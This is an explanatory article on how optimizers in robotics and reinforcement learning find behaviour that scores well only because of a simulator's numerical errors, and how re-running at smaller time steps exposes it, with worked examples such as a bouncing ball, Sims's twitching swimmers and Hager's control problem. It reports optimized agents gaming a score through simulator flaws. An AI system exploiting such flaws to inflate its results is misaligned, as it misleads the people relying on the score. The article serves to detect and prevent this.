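# Re-simulating at smaller time steps to detect behaviour that exploits a simulator's numerical errors

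## What is a discretization exploit, and what does a refinement test check?

A physics simulator calculates how bodies move under forces such as gravity, friction and motor torque. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use simulators to find behaviour automatically. An optimizer, such as an evolutionary algorithm or a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a controller by trial and reward, tries many behaviours in the simulator and keeps those with high scores. The simulator advances time in finite steps, which introduce small errors. A discretization exploit is behaviour whose high score depends on those errors. A refinement test checks for such exploits by running the chosen behaviour again with smaller steps, tighter solver settings or a different rule for advancing the state, and comparing the outcomes.

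### How a simulator advances in steps

The state of a simulated world consists mainly of positions and velocities. One update carries it from time t to time t + h, where h is the physics step. The program works out the forces, turns them into accelerations, and passes these to the integrator, the rule that computes the next state from the present one. A common rule, semi-implicit Euler, has two lines, with q for position, v for velocity and a for acceleration:

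v(t + h) = v(t) + h · a(t)

q(t + h) = q(t) + h · v(t + h)

Both lines treat a continuously changing quantity as constant during each step, which introduces the error. According to MuJoCo's *Computation*, the mathematical chapter in the manual of a simulator that many robotics groups use, this rule is standard in physics simulation. MuJoCo also offers a fourth-order Runge–Kutta rule, which evaluates the forces four times per step and is more accurate for energy-conserving systems.

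A simulator handles contact separately, using a contact solver. When a foot presses on the ground, the force between them must be just large enough to stop the foot from sinking in, and when there are many contacts, each force depends on the others. According to DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, a short guide to another robotics simulator, each update computes accelerations, updates velocities, corrects those velocities with impulses (force multiplied by time) from the solver, and then updates positions. Solvers usually improve a guess over several passes and then stop. The MuJoCo manual reports that for typical robot models, ten passes of one common method come so close to the true optimum that the difference doesn't matter in practice. On harder problems, stopping early adds to the error caused by the time step.

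The physics step also differs from the control step, the interval between two decisions of the controller (or policy). In the forum thread *Is there a way to change the actions only after 150ms*, hosei2, a user of Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator, ran the physics in steps of 0.05 s and wanted a new action every 0.15 s. A reply suggested setting the number of physics steps per action to three and warned that steps of 0.05 s might reduce accuracy. An audit that shrinks the physics step should normally leave the control step alone, since a policy that acts more often is a different policy.

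### A ball that meets the floor between two steps

A 1 kg ball, treated as a point, falls from a height of 1 m under gravity of 10 m/s². The floor pushes back like a spring, with a force of 2,000 newtons for every metre of penetration. The spring has no damping, so in the exact solution of these equations the ball returns to 1 m after every bounce.

With semi-implicit Euler and a step of 0.05 s, the ball is 10 cm above the floor after eight steps and 12.5 cm below the surface after nine, still moving down at 4.5 m/s. The program never computed the moment of contact between those steps. In the exact motion, the spring would have slowed the ball as it compressed, storing the kinetic energy the ball lost. Here the spring is compressed by 12.5 cm, but the ball has lost no speed to it. The program then applies the matching force, 250 newtons, for the whole of the next step, so the ball leaves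 the floor at 7.5 m/s and climbs to 2.9 m.

With a step of 0.005 s the ball first shows up 1.25 mm below the surface, and it bounces to 1.01 m.

A large step can also make the simulator miss a collision. If the floor were a slab 10 cm thick, the ball would be underneath it by the ninth step and no contact would register. DART lists such missed collisions, which engineers call tunneling, among the likely effects of a large step.

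Numerical error is the difference between the simulated result and the exact solution of the simulator's equations. In the example, it is nearly 1.9 m of bounce height at the coarse step and about 1 cm at the fine one. Modelling error is the difference between the simulator's equations and the real system. It is large here at any step size, because in the exact solution the ball sinks more than 10 cm into the floor and loses no energy, which no real ball does. Convergence means the results approach a fixed value as the physics step shrinks. Consistency means this value is the solution of the continuous-time equations the simulator is meant to solve.

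A simulator can converge without being consistent. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, describe an effect called gliding, in which a sliding object hovers above the surface at a distance proportional to its speed, and they report that in contact models like MuJoCo's the gap does not vanish as the step shrinks. Whether that counts as numerical or modelling error depends on which equations one takes as the intended ones. The MuJoCo developers defend their soft contact model as an approximation to reality in its own right, and argue that an object pushed sideways on a soft surface ought to rise a little. So the line between the two errors is clean in the definitions and less clean in practice. (Some contact simulators do not settle on any value at all.)

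Robotics simulations normally contain some numerical error. Kurtz and Castro trace the fixed time step in most robotics simulators to computer graphics and games, where speed matters more than accuracy. They contrast it with aerospace and automotive engineering tools, which adjust the step automatically to meet an accuracy set by the user. The MuJoCo manual calls the time step perhaps the most important parameter a user can adjust. A step that is too large makes the simulation unstable, and one that is too small wastes computing time. Someone who needs millions of trials therefore has a strong reason to use a step near the large end of the usable range.

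### Why an optimizer collects errors in its favour

Now suppose an optimizer can choose the height from which the ball falls, and its score is the height of the bounce. Working through the same two lines of arithmetic by hand gives the following results for three candidate heights.

| Release height | Bounce, step 0.05 s | Bounce, step 0.005 s | Bounce, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.925 m | 11.4 m | 0.91 m | 0.925 m |
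| 1.000 m | 2.9 m | 1.01 m | 1.000 m |
| 1.045 m | 0.45 m | 1.05 m | 1.045 m |

The release height determines how deep the ball is when the program first registers contact, and that depth determines how much energy the simulator wrongly adds. Dropped from 1.045 m, the ball is shallow at first contact and rebounds to less than half its original height. Dropped from 0.925 m, it is 20 cm deep and rebounds to the height of a three-storey house. An optimizer settles on the bottom of the range because the score is highest there, whereas a person who tried a few arbitrary heights would just see a noisy simulator.

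A step of 0.05 s is too coarse for so stiff a spring. The MuJoCo manual's rule of thumb puts the stability limit for springs at about 2 divided by the highest natural frequency, which is 0.045 s here. But the problem can persist at a stable step. With a spring half as stiff, the limit rises to 0.063 s, so the 0.05 s step is below it, yet the drop from 0.925 m still rebounds to 1.175 m.

An optimizer can exploit a simulator's errors without detecting them, because the search keeps and varies behaviours whose scores are raised by an error and drops those whose scores are lowered. The errors in the winning behaviour are therefore a very biased sample of the simulator's errors, and accuracy measured on ordinary motion is a poor guide to them. An evolutionary run with 300 candidates per generation and 100 generations makes 30,000 trials, so an error that one random candidate in ten thousand would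 trigger turns up about three times by chance alone. One occurrence can be enough if the best scorers leave the most offspring.

### Swimmers that twitch and robots that sink

Karl Sims used those figures in 1994 to evolve virtual creatures while he was at the computer maker Thinking Machines. The creatures had bodies of connected blocks and small networks that drove their joints, and Sims selected them for swimming, walking or jumping. He warned at the time that evolving creatures would inevitably discover and exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even round-off error, the tiny loss from storing numbers with finitely many digits. His web page still links to a reel of bloopers in which, as he writes in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, "unexpected methods of cheating were discovered".

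*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, describes some of the exploits that evolved in Sims's simulator. The simulator at first used a simple Euler integrator, which worked well for ordinary motion. Some swimmers evolved a twitch of small body parts so rapid that the integration errors accumulated into free energy, and the creatures shot through the water. The simulator that Sims later described in print used a Runge–Kutta rule with an error estimate, and it shortened its time step when the estimate, or a new penetration, grew too large. His jumpers exploited an ordinary programming bug. They knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. There is no particular reason to expect a smaller step to fix that bug.

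The soft-robot case in the same collection is closer to the falling ball. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes of robots made of soft cells. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step using the heuristic that robots with more cells are less stable and need smaller steps. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which were therefore simulated with a large step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between two steps, before the program detected a collision, and the force that corrected the overlap added energy as it pushed them out. As a result, the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

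In this setup the optimizer could change the size of the numerical error, because body shape set the time step. To fix the exploit, the researchers raised the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed the step rule so that cells penetrated the ground less. Only the new step rule and, through the old heuristic, the size limit reduce numerical error. The extra damping changes the modelled physics so that the energy gained from the error dissipates.

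Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection is good evidence that discretization exploits happen, but it doesn't show how often.

### Why the problem does not go away with a better simulator

A recent theoretical result makes it doubtful that care in building the simulator is enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the universities of Edinburgh and Stanford, works with transition models, meaning rules that give the probability of each next state from the present state and action. Write J_T(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under model T, with later rewards discounted. Two models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

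J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

This means the models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, in the two columns for the ball, a release from 0.925 m ranks above one from 1.045 m at the coarse step but below it at the fine step.

The main theorem is that on any policy set containing an open region (roughly, a policy together with all small variations of it), two models are always exploitable unless they order all the policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. This also holds for the set of all near-optimal policies, so the disagreements are not limited to bad behaviour. The proof compares gradients. If some small change to a policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other, a step in that direction gives two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere, one of the two exceptions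 must hold.

This is an existence result, and a weak one in some respects. The disagreement may be tiny, and an optimizer may never come across it. The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions, whereas a physics simulator works with positions and velocities that vary continuously, and the paper leaves that case open. It does offer a graded version, in which small inversions are tolerable. With rewards between 0 and 1, no inversion larger than ε can occur if

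1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ),

where γ is the discount factor, 1/(1 − γ) is the effective planning horizon, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for a single step (0 if they always agree, 1 if they can disagree completely). For simulators this guarantee is less useful than it looks. Most are deterministic, and two deterministic predictions that differ by a micrometre are at total variation distance 1, the same as two that differ by a metre. The exact version of the bound then guarantees safety only for a horizon of 1 + ε, which is hardly planning at all. So the theory gives a reason to expect exploits and no practical way to bound them for two step sizes of the same simulator. Someone has to run the behaviour and look.

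### What the refinement test can find

A refinement test checks whether a behaviour's outcome persists when the numerical error gets smaller. The auditor takes the behaviour that the optimizer chose and the score it earned, then reruns the behaviour with a physics step of a half or a tenth of the original, a tighter solver tolerance, or another integrator. Masses, stiffnesses, friction and the task stay the same. The release from 0.925 m clearly fails, with 11.4 m at one step size and 0.91 m at a tenth of it.

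The test checks only for numerical error, because the equations stay the same. The ball that returns to its full height after every bounce passes at a fine step and at a finer one. No real floor would allow that motion, but it is exactly what the equations for an undamped spring floor give.

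## How is a refinement test carried out?

Before changing anything, the auditor has to reproduce the original score. If a rerun at the original step gives a different score, a difference at a smaller step could have the same unknown cause. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, an audit of simulated robot tests, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) got exact repeats only when they rebuilt each scene from its random seed, applied the recorded motor commands from the first physics step, and restored values that the benchmark's code writes between steps, such as the solver's starting guess. They then changed one setting per rerun, which is also a good rule for a refinement test.

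### Shrinking the physics step and nothing else

In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to trap a football and lift a suitcase without cameras. Their policy makes 50 decisions per second and their simulator uses a 5 ms physics step, so each action lasts four physics steps. An auditor refining this setup would use 2.5 ms with 8 physics steps per action, then 1.25 ms with 16, which keeps the control step at 20 ms. If the auditor kept four physics steps per action, the policy would act 200 times per second at the smallest step.

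Other settings can depend on the step size less obviously. A configuration file may give episode length or sensor delay in physics steps, or set the simulator to add a reward or apply a random push at every step. The auditor has to convert all of these into seconds.

The humanoid's policy outputs desired joint positions, which a low-level controller turns into torques using one term proportional to the position error and another that opposes the joint's speed. If the simulator runs this controller once per physics step, a smaller step also makes the controller update the torques more often. This is arguably closer to the real robot, whose motors run the controller at high frequency, but the rerun then changes both the physics step and the controller's update rate. Holding each torque constant for the original 5 ms keeps the update rate fixed, so only the physics step changes.

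Some simulators calculate physical constants from the time step h. Kurtz and Castro model a joint's end stop as a spring whose stiffness is proportional to 1/h², so halving the step makes the spring four times as stiff. This is deliberate, because the spring approximates a rigid stop, but it means that a refinement test changes the joint's equations as well as the time step.

### Why three step sizes

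Two runs at different time steps show whether the result changes, and a third shows whether the changes shrink as the step gets smaller. Most of the formal procedure comes from computational fluid dynamics, where engineers refine the grid on which they calculate a flow. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, recommends three levels of refinement and notes that the refinement may be in space or in time. Ansys' *Numerical Errors*, part of the manual for a commercial flow simulator, applies the same process to time steps.

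The ratio between neighbouring step sizes should be at least 1.1, according to the NPARC Alliance tutorial, because other errors hide the effect of a smaller change. Halving the step is convenient because it keeps the number of physics steps per action whole. When finer runs take too much compute, a coarser run can serve as the third (10 ms with two steps per action for the humanoid), though the simulation may become unstable at the larger step.

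It is safest to tighten the contact solver's tolerance before the first run and keep it tight for all three runs. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, advises keeping both round-off error and the error from stopping an iterative solver early at least 100 times smaller than the error from the time step. The time-step error shrinks as the step does, so with a tolerance that was good enough at 5 ms, the solver's error may dominate at 1.25 ms.

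Round-off limits how small the time step can usefully be. Single-precision numbers, which simulators on graphics processors commonly use, carry about seven significant digits. At 10 m from the origin, neighbouring numbers are about a thousandth of a millimetre apart. A body there with a speed of 1 cm/s should move a tenth of that distance in a step of 0.00001 s, so its new position rounds back to the old one and it never moves.

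### Comparing the score and the physics behind it

A score can exaggerate a change or hide one. Bhatt and colleagues count a football episode as a success if the foot touches the ball for more than one second in total. If the contact time falls from 1.02 s to 0.98 s at the finer step, the episode changes from success to failure although the motion is nearly the same. A fall from 4 s to 1.1 s is a large change, but the episode still counts as a success.

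The auditor should record quantities such as contact time, top speed, deepest penetration, peak contact force and energy. Energy is especially useful for catching motion powered by numerical errors. In a closed system without motors or friction, energy should stay constant. If there are motors or friction, the auditor compares the change in energy with the motors' work minus the losses.

A coarse step can also make energy useless as a check. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) examined Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum from the Gymnasium library of test problems. Over a fixed stretch of simulated time, its relative energy drift was 3.55 × 10⁻³ at the standard step of 0.2 s, 4.19 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.05 s and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ at 0.01 s. The drift at the standard step was too large for the energy check to detect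 a 1% error in the length of a link. At 0.05 s, the check detected errors of 0.1%.

They also found that Reacher, a simulated arm in the same library, reports joint angles from the end of the step alongside a fingertip position calculated earlier in the step. The mismatch is only about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and one extra call to recompute positions removes it. But the error from such a lag should shrink as the time step does, so it could be mistaken for integration error in a refinement test. The auditor should therefore compare only values from the same instant.

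### Stable, fading, growing or erratic

Write f₁ for the result at the finest step, f₂ for the middle one and f₃ for the coarsest. Mousaviraad and Dogan (2013), in *V&V Procedures for CFD Labs*, a university course handout, summarise three such runs with a convergence ratio:

R = (f₂ − f₁) / (f₃ − f₂)

If R is between 0 and 1, the second refinement moved the result in the same direction as the first, but by less. If R is above 1, the second change was larger. If R is negative, the result reversed direction. Terziev's *Discretisation uncertainty estimator*, an online calculator for flow simulations, uses cut-offs of −1 and 1, because a result that swings back and forth by less each time may still be settling.

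Most outcomes in an audit of optimized behaviour fit one of four descriptions. A result is stable if the scores from the finer runs stay within a margin of the original score that the auditor fixed beforehand, say 5%. It is fading if the score moves steadily towards what ordinary behaviour earns. Both patterns usually give an R between 0 and 1, so the auditor can tell them apart only by the size of the total change. A growing result has an R above 1 and shows no sign of approaching a limit, so the auditor needs smaller steps before concluding anything. An erratic result jumps up and down, possibly by chance.

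The falling ball from the last section shows why it helps to check the size of the change before the ratio. Released from 0.925 m, the ball bounces to 11.425 m at a step of 0.05 s. Halving the step three times gives 1.003 m, 0.973 m and 0.916 m, and the exact answer is 0.925 m. R is 0.003 for the three coarsest runs, and the exploit has clearly faded. R is 1.9 for the three finest, which formally counts as growing, although all three are within 9% of the exact answer. The cause is again the ball's depth when the program first registers contact, which doesn't shrink smoothly with the step. It is 3.1 cm at a step of 0.025 s, 0.5 cm at 0.0125 s and 1.8 cm at 0.00625 s.

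### An oscillator that gains energy

Errors follow a neater pattern in a system without contact. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, swinging at 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 swings per second. Write x for its position, v for its velocity and ω for the 10 rad/s. Explicit Euler, the simplest integrator, calculates both new values from the old ones:

x(t + h) = x + h·v

v(t + h) = v − h·ω²·x

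It differs from the semi-implicit rule only in using the old velocity to update the position. The energy per kilogram is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². Putting the new values into this formula produces two cross terms, −hω²xv and +hω²xv, which cancel. What remains is

E(t + h) = E(t) · (1 + (ωh)²)

Each update therefore multiplies the energy by a factor slightly above 1, regardless of the weight's motion. One simulated second takes 1/h updates, so this factor is applied 1/h times. The true ratio of final to initial energy is 1.

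| Step | Updates in 1 s | Energy ratio | Error | Error if exactly proportional to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 100 | 2.705 | 1.705 | 1 |
| 0.001 s | 1,000 | 1.105 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 s | 10,000 | 1.010 | 0.01005 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 s | 100,000 | 1.001 | 0.0010005 | 0.001 |

If the score were the energy after one second, the result would be a clear case of fading. Changing the integrator would also expose the numerical error. With the semi-implicit rule at 0.01 s, the energy varies by about 5% either way but doesn't drift.

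### From three runs to an error estimate

When the step is small enough, the error of a method is nearly proportional to a power of the step:

f(h) ≈ f(0) + C·hᵖ

Here f(0) is the value at zero step size, C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. Explicit Euler has order 1 in theory, so halving the step should halve the error. Three runs with a constant ratio r between their steps are enough to calculate p from the results, because f(0) and C drop out:

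p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

For the oscillator at time steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 s, the refinement ratio r is 10 and the differences between successive results are 1.5996 and 0.0951. The ratio of these differences is 16.8, which gives an observed order of accuracy p of 1.23.

Richardson extrapolation uses the same assumption to estimate the result at zero step size:

f(0) ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1)

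The estimate comes to 1.0040, closer to the true value of 1 than any of the three runs. But the extrapolation corrects the answer without saying how far to trust it. For that, the engineer Patrick Roache proposed the grid convergence index in 1994. It turns the correction into a relative error band around the finest run:

GCI = F · |f₂ − f₁| / (|f₁| · (rᵖ − 1))

F is a safety factor, needed because the true value is as likely to lie beyond the extrapolated one as short of it. A band with F = 1 would therefore contain the true value only about half the time.

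The index replaces the plain percentage difference between two runs, which people often report but which can be misleading. Roy shows that a 5% difference means an error of about 0.7% for a third-order method with halved steps, but about 9% for a first-order method whose steps differ by a factor of 1.5.

The safety factor F is usually 3 for two runs and 1.25 for three. With F = 1.25, the index for the oscillator is 0.74%, but the finest run is off by 1.0%, so the true value lies outside the error band.

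The coarsest run causes the formulas to underestimate the error that remains at the finest step. For small steps the oscillator's energy ratio is close to e¹⁰⁰ʰ, which expands to 1 + 100h + 5,000h² + …, and the formulas assume that only the 100h term matters. That is nearly right at a step of 0.0001 s, where this term contributes 0.01 and all the later terms together about 0.00005. At 0.01 s it contributes 1 and the later terms about 0.7, so the formula for p gives too high a power, which lowers the error estimate.

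Replacing the coarsest run with one at 0.00001 s changes the observed order to 1.02. The extrapolated value becomes 1.00005, and the index is 0.12%, compared with a true error of 0.10%. Starting at 0.01 s and halving the step only twice would give a much less reliable error estimate. The three ratios would be 2.705, 1.648 and 1.284, with an observed order of 1.54. The index would be 19%, while the finest run's true error would be 28%.

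Engineers call the range of steps where the first term dominates the asymptotic range. Phillips and Roy (2014) stress that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only in this range, which may begin only at surprisingly small steps. Lockard, a NASA researcher, cites an earlier finding that simulations of steady flows often need an error as small as 0.1% before they show the expected order of accuracy.

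It is therefore worth testing whether the runs are in that range, but one common test cannot show this when p is calculated from the same three runs. The NPARC Alliance tutorial calculates the index for the two finest runs and for the two coarsest, divides the coarse index by rᵖ times the fine one, and takes a result near 1 as confirmation. Its example, the pressure recovered by a supersonic air inlet, gives 1.002. When p comes from those three runs, the expression reduces to f₁/f₂, so a result near 1 shows only that the two finest answers are close.

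Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one is a better test, because it can fail. According to Roy, Roache recommends the small safety factor only when the two orders match. In the first three oscillator runs, the observed order is 1.23 and the theoretical order is 1, so the rule calls for a safety factor of F = 3. The index is then 1.8%, and the band does contain the true value. Roy warns that farther from the asymptotic range, no safety factor is sure to be large enough.

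If the exact answer is known, two runs are enough to calculate an observed order of convergence. Acrobot's true energy drift is zero, so the published figures give an order of 4.9 between the two larger steps and 3.5 between the two smaller ones, compared with a theoretical order of four for its integrator. The drift clearly approaches zero as the step shrinks, but the rate isn't steady enough to extrapolate with much confidence.

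Richardson extrapolation assumes smooth solutions, but collisions are not smooth. The ball's three coarsest runs, for example, have an observed order above 8, although the integrator's theoretical order is 1. For behaviour with many impacts, the raw results at each step size, compared with a margin chosen in advance, are more trustworthy than an extrapolated value.

### A refinement test inside every step

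An integrator with error control makes this comparison throughout the simulation and adjusts the step size as it goes. Kurtz and Castro built one, CENIC, for robots in contact with objects. It uses step-doubling, which calculates the next state twice from the present state, once with a full step and once with two half steps. The difference between the two answers is the error estimate e. For a first-order method, the error in a single step is proportional to the square of the step size.

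The user sets a tolerance ε instead of a step size. If e is below ε, the program accepts the answer from the two half steps and moves on. Otherwise it throws both away and tries again. In either case it picks the size of the next attempt from

h_new = h · √(ε/e)

In practice CENIC multiplies this value by 0.9 for safety, never lets the step grow more than fivefold at once, and ignores small adjustments.

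Suppose the oscillator is at rest at x = 1 m, and the program tries an explicit Euler step of 10 ms with a tolerance of 1 mm. The full step leaves the weight at 1 m, because its velocity at the start of the step is zero. The two half steps put it at 0.9975 m. The difference is 2.5 mm, so the program rejects the step. The formula gives a new step size of 6.3 ms, which the safety factor reduces to 5.7 ms. At that size the difference is 0.8 mm, so the step passes.

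An adaptive solver's tolerance limits the error in each step, but errors can still build up over a run. If explicit Euler kept to a step of 5.7 ms for one second, the oscillator would end with about 1.8 times its initial energy. A refinement test is therefore still needed with error control. The auditor reruns the behaviour with the tolerance ten times tighter, and then ten times tighter again, instead of shrinking the step as in a fixed-step simulator.

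The tolerance also depends on what the program counts as error. The full state includes positions and velocities, and a ball's velocity reverses almost at once when it hits a table. If two simulations of a ball landing at 4.5 m/s have it bounce 1 ms apart, their velocities differ by 9 m/s for that millisecond, while their positions never differ by more than about 9 mm. An integrator that compares the full state has to take tiny steps through every impact to reduce the velocity difference.

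CENIC compares only positions. It scales each coordinate to a common unit and takes the largest difference. Kurtz and Castro report that this made CENIC more than ten times faster on problems with many contacts, and that it still detects objects that rattle or pass through each other, since both affect positions. They argue that CENIC can ignore velocities because its contact solver calculates sliding speeds accurately even in large steps. Conventional integrators have to check velocities to keep friction stable.

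A check that compares only positions can miss errors in velocity. With a step of 1 ms and a tolerance of about 1 mm, the two answers can differ by roughly 1 m/s in velocity and still pass. Both answers for the next step then start from the accepted velocity, so no later comparison reveals the error. If a score depends on speed, energy or the force of an impact, the auditor should compare those quantities directly between runs at different tolerances.

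### What the test costs

Halving the step doubles the number of updates and roughly doubles the running time. In one of Kurtz and Castro's robot scenes, going from 2 ms to 1 ms slowed the simulation from 43% of real-time speed to 21%. If the step is halved twice, the two reruns together take about 2 + 4 = 6 times as long as the original run. If it is divided by 10 twice, they take about 10 + 100 = 110 times as long.

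Re-simulating at smaller time steps adds little computation if only the selected behaviour is tested. For example, Bhatt and colleagues trained their football policy for 5,000 rounds with 4,096 simulated robots, each making 24 decisions per round, for a total of about 490 million control steps. Evaluating the finished policy on 4,096 episodes of 6 s takes about 1.2 million control steps. Repeating that evaluation at a half and a quarter of the physics step would add the equivalent of 7.4 million, or 1.5% of the simulation done in training.

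Rerunning only suspicious episodes reduces the computation further. Zhou and colleagues monitored 2,060 episodes of one robot policy for objects that suddenly shot away from a contact. They found such events in 80 episodes, so rerunning just those means repeating less than 4% of the total. Their reruns varied settings such as object mass and solver iterations, but the same selection would work for reruns at a smaller physics step. The monitoring adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing to every physics step in one of the simulators, and it finds only the kind of event that someone thought to look for.

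An error estimate from one refinement study is unreliable for behaviour found by an optimizer, because the optimizer looks for behaviour on which the simulator's error is unusually large. The NPARC Alliance tutorial describes reusing one estimate in design studies with many similar simulations. The designer estimates the coarse grid's error once and then runs everything on that grid, assuming the error stays similar. Roy's rule is to repeat the estimate for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones, as the winner of a long search nearly always does.

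A few ordinary behaviours should be rerun in the same way, as controls. If they lose as much of their score as the winning behaviour does, the coarse step is a problem for the whole simulation, and the winning behaviour's loss is weak evidence of an exploit. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of control on 133 episodes without a suspicious contact, and their change to the simulator altered none of the outcomes.

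## Should the audit replay the actions, rerun the policy or optimize again?

An auditor who shrinks the physics step has to decide what to keep from the original run. An open-loop replay applies each recorded action at its original simulation time, without running the policy. A closed-loop rerun keeps the policy and lets it choose its actions again as the finer simulation runs. A fresh optimization keeps only the task and searches again at the smaller step.

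Rerunning the policy in closed loop is usually the most useful way to judge one particular behaviour, and replaying its actions in open loop helps to find when the two simulations diverge. Optimizing again instead shows how well any behaviour can score at the smaller step, and it takes the most compute. For the football policy in the last section, training again at a quarter of the physics step would take about four times the original simulation compute, whereas rerunning the finished policy at a half and a quarter of the step added 1.5%.

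Each design can condemn sound behaviour or clear an exploit:

| Design | What stays fixed | How it condemns sound behaviour | How it clears an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | The action at each moment | Small differences grow in an unstable task | The replay starts from a state that already contains the error |
| Closed-loop rerun | The policy and its control step | The policy's inputs change with the physics step | The policy earns the score in another way |
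| Fresh optimization | The task and the optimizer | The search does worse at the smaller step | The optimizer finds the exploit again |

### An exploit that every new optimization finds again

Hager (2000), in *Runge-Kutta methods in optimal control and the transformed adjoint system*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The state x is a single number that starts at 1 and grows if left alone. A control u pushes it up or down:

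x′ = x/2 + u

The task is to choose u over one second so that this cost is as small as possible:

½ ∫₀¹ (u² + 2x²) dt

The cost increases with the size of both the state and the control. With no control, the cost is 1.718. The best control starts at −1.73, shrinks to zero by the end, and gives a cost of 0.864.

To solve the problem on a computer, Hager uses the midpoint rule, a Runge–Kutta method that is second-order accurate for ordinary simulation. It first estimates the state halfway through the step and then uses the rate of change there for the whole step:

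x_{k+1/2} = x_k + (h/2)(x_k/2 + u_k)

x_{k+1} = x_k + h(x_{k+1/2}/2 + u_{k+1/2})

The optimizer picks two control values per step, u_k at the start and u_{k+1/2} in the middle. The program adds up the cost from the midpoint values only:

(h/2) Σ (u²_{k+1/2} + 2x²_{k+1/2})

u_k adds nothing to the cost and affects only the estimate of the midpoint state. Hager sets u_k = −(4+h)x_k/(2h) and u_{k+1/2} = 0. In the first line, the control then contributes −(1 + h/4)x_k, which cancels the remaining (1 + h/4)x_k, so the midpoint state is 0. In the second line, both terms in the bracket are 0, so x_{k+1} = x_k. The state therefore starts every step at 1, but the cost includes it only at the midpoints, where it is 0, so the total cost is 0. No control can do better, because the cost is a sum of squares.

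This works for any h. An auditor who optimizes again at h = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 gets a cost of 0 each time. The result looks perfectly converged, but its error equals the entire true cost.

Accurately simulating the same control exposes the exploit. With h = 0.1, u_k is −20.5, and holding each control value for half a step gives a train of ten pulses, each lasting 0.05 s. In an open-loop replay, the first pulse brings the state from 1 to about 0, and the other nine push it to about −11.8. The control contributes 105 to the objective, and the state adds about 40.

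The outcome is milder if the auditor uses the formula for u_k as a feedback policy on the accurately simulated state. After the first pulse the state is −0.013, so later pulses are tiny. The control cost is 10.5, nearly all from the first pulse. That is still about 12 times the cost of the best control.

| Step h | Cost found by optimizing | Control cost, open-loop replay | Control cost, closed-loop rerun |
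|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 105 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 410 | 20.5 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 1,620 | 40.5 |

The closed-loop cost is (4+h)²/(16h), which grows like 1/h as h shrinks. Halving the step makes the pulse twice as strong and half as long, and the cost depends on the square of the strength, so the cost roughly doubles. In the open-loop replay the number of full-strength pulses doubles as well, so the cost grows like 1/h².

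The auditor can see this without a better integrator by using the midpoint rule at h = 0.05, provided that the control from the 0.1 run keeps its original timing. Each pulse then fills a whole step, so u_k and u_{k+1/2} are both −20.5 and the pulse counts towards the control cost, which again comes to 105.

Hager traces the failure to the weights of the integrator. A Runge–Kutta rule calculates the rate of change at several points in a step and takes a weighted average. The midpoint rule gives the start of the step a weight of 0. Hager proves that if every weight is positive, the problem is smooth, and the cost rises steeply enough around the true optimum, then for small steps the discretized problem has a solution near the true one, which it approaches as the step shrinks. Dontchev, Hager and Veliov (2000), in *Second-Order Runge–Kutta Approximations in Control Constrained Optimal Control*,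 repair the midpoint rule by using one control value for the whole step, so every control the optimizer applies counts toward the cost. With that change, the optimized cost at h = 0.1 is 0.866, within 0.2% of the true value.

The theorem guarantees a local minimum near the true solution, but it doesn't rule out a false minimum elsewhere with a lower objective value, which a wide search might find. It also assumes smooth dynamics, so it doesn't cover motion with impacts.

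Optimizing again can also raise a false alarm, because the errors may shrink at a lower order than they do in simulation. Hager compares two integrators that are both third-order accurate for simulation. When he optimizes the control problem with each, the errors shrink at order 3.09 with the first and 2.02 with the second, because optimization imposes an extra condition on the weights that only the first meets. On a 193-day spacecraft transfer from Earth's orbit to Mars's, divided into 500 steps, the estimated errors in the distance from the Sun are at most 1.2 km with the first and 230 km with the second. Neither result is an exploit, but an auditor who expected third-order convergence might suspect the second.

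### When the new search does worse

If the score falls after optimizing again at a smaller time step, the cause may be a harder search rather than the loss of a numerical exploit. This happens easily in reinforcement learning if the auditor keeps one action per physics step, because the control step then shrinks too.

*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) concludes that two standard methods, DQN and DDPG, are not at all robust to changes in the control step and perform poorly when it is small. Both train a neural network to estimate the total reward that follows if the policy takes a given action in a given state and behaves as usual afterwards. An action that lasts 20 ms can change this total noticeably, but one that lasts 1 ms changes it about 20 times less, while the network's error need not shrink. As the step approaches zero, all actions look equally good.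 The paper proposes a modified algorithm that is more robust.

Łyskawa and Wawrzyński (2021) name two further obstacles in *ACERAC*. The first is that most methods explore by adding independent random noise to each action, and with very short actions the noise largely averages out. In 0.1 s, a robot that acts 1,000 times per second adds noise 100 times, while one that acts 50 times per second adds it 5 times. The average of the 100 values is typically about 4.5 times smaller than the average of the 5, so the faster robot explores much less. The second obstacle is that the discount factor has to be closer to 1 to cover the same stretch of time, and learning tends to become less stable at such values. A factor of 0.99 at 50 actions per second corresponds to about 0.9995 at 1,000. Their method, which makes successive noise values resemble each other, did better than four alternatives in most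 of their tests on simulated walking and running bodies.

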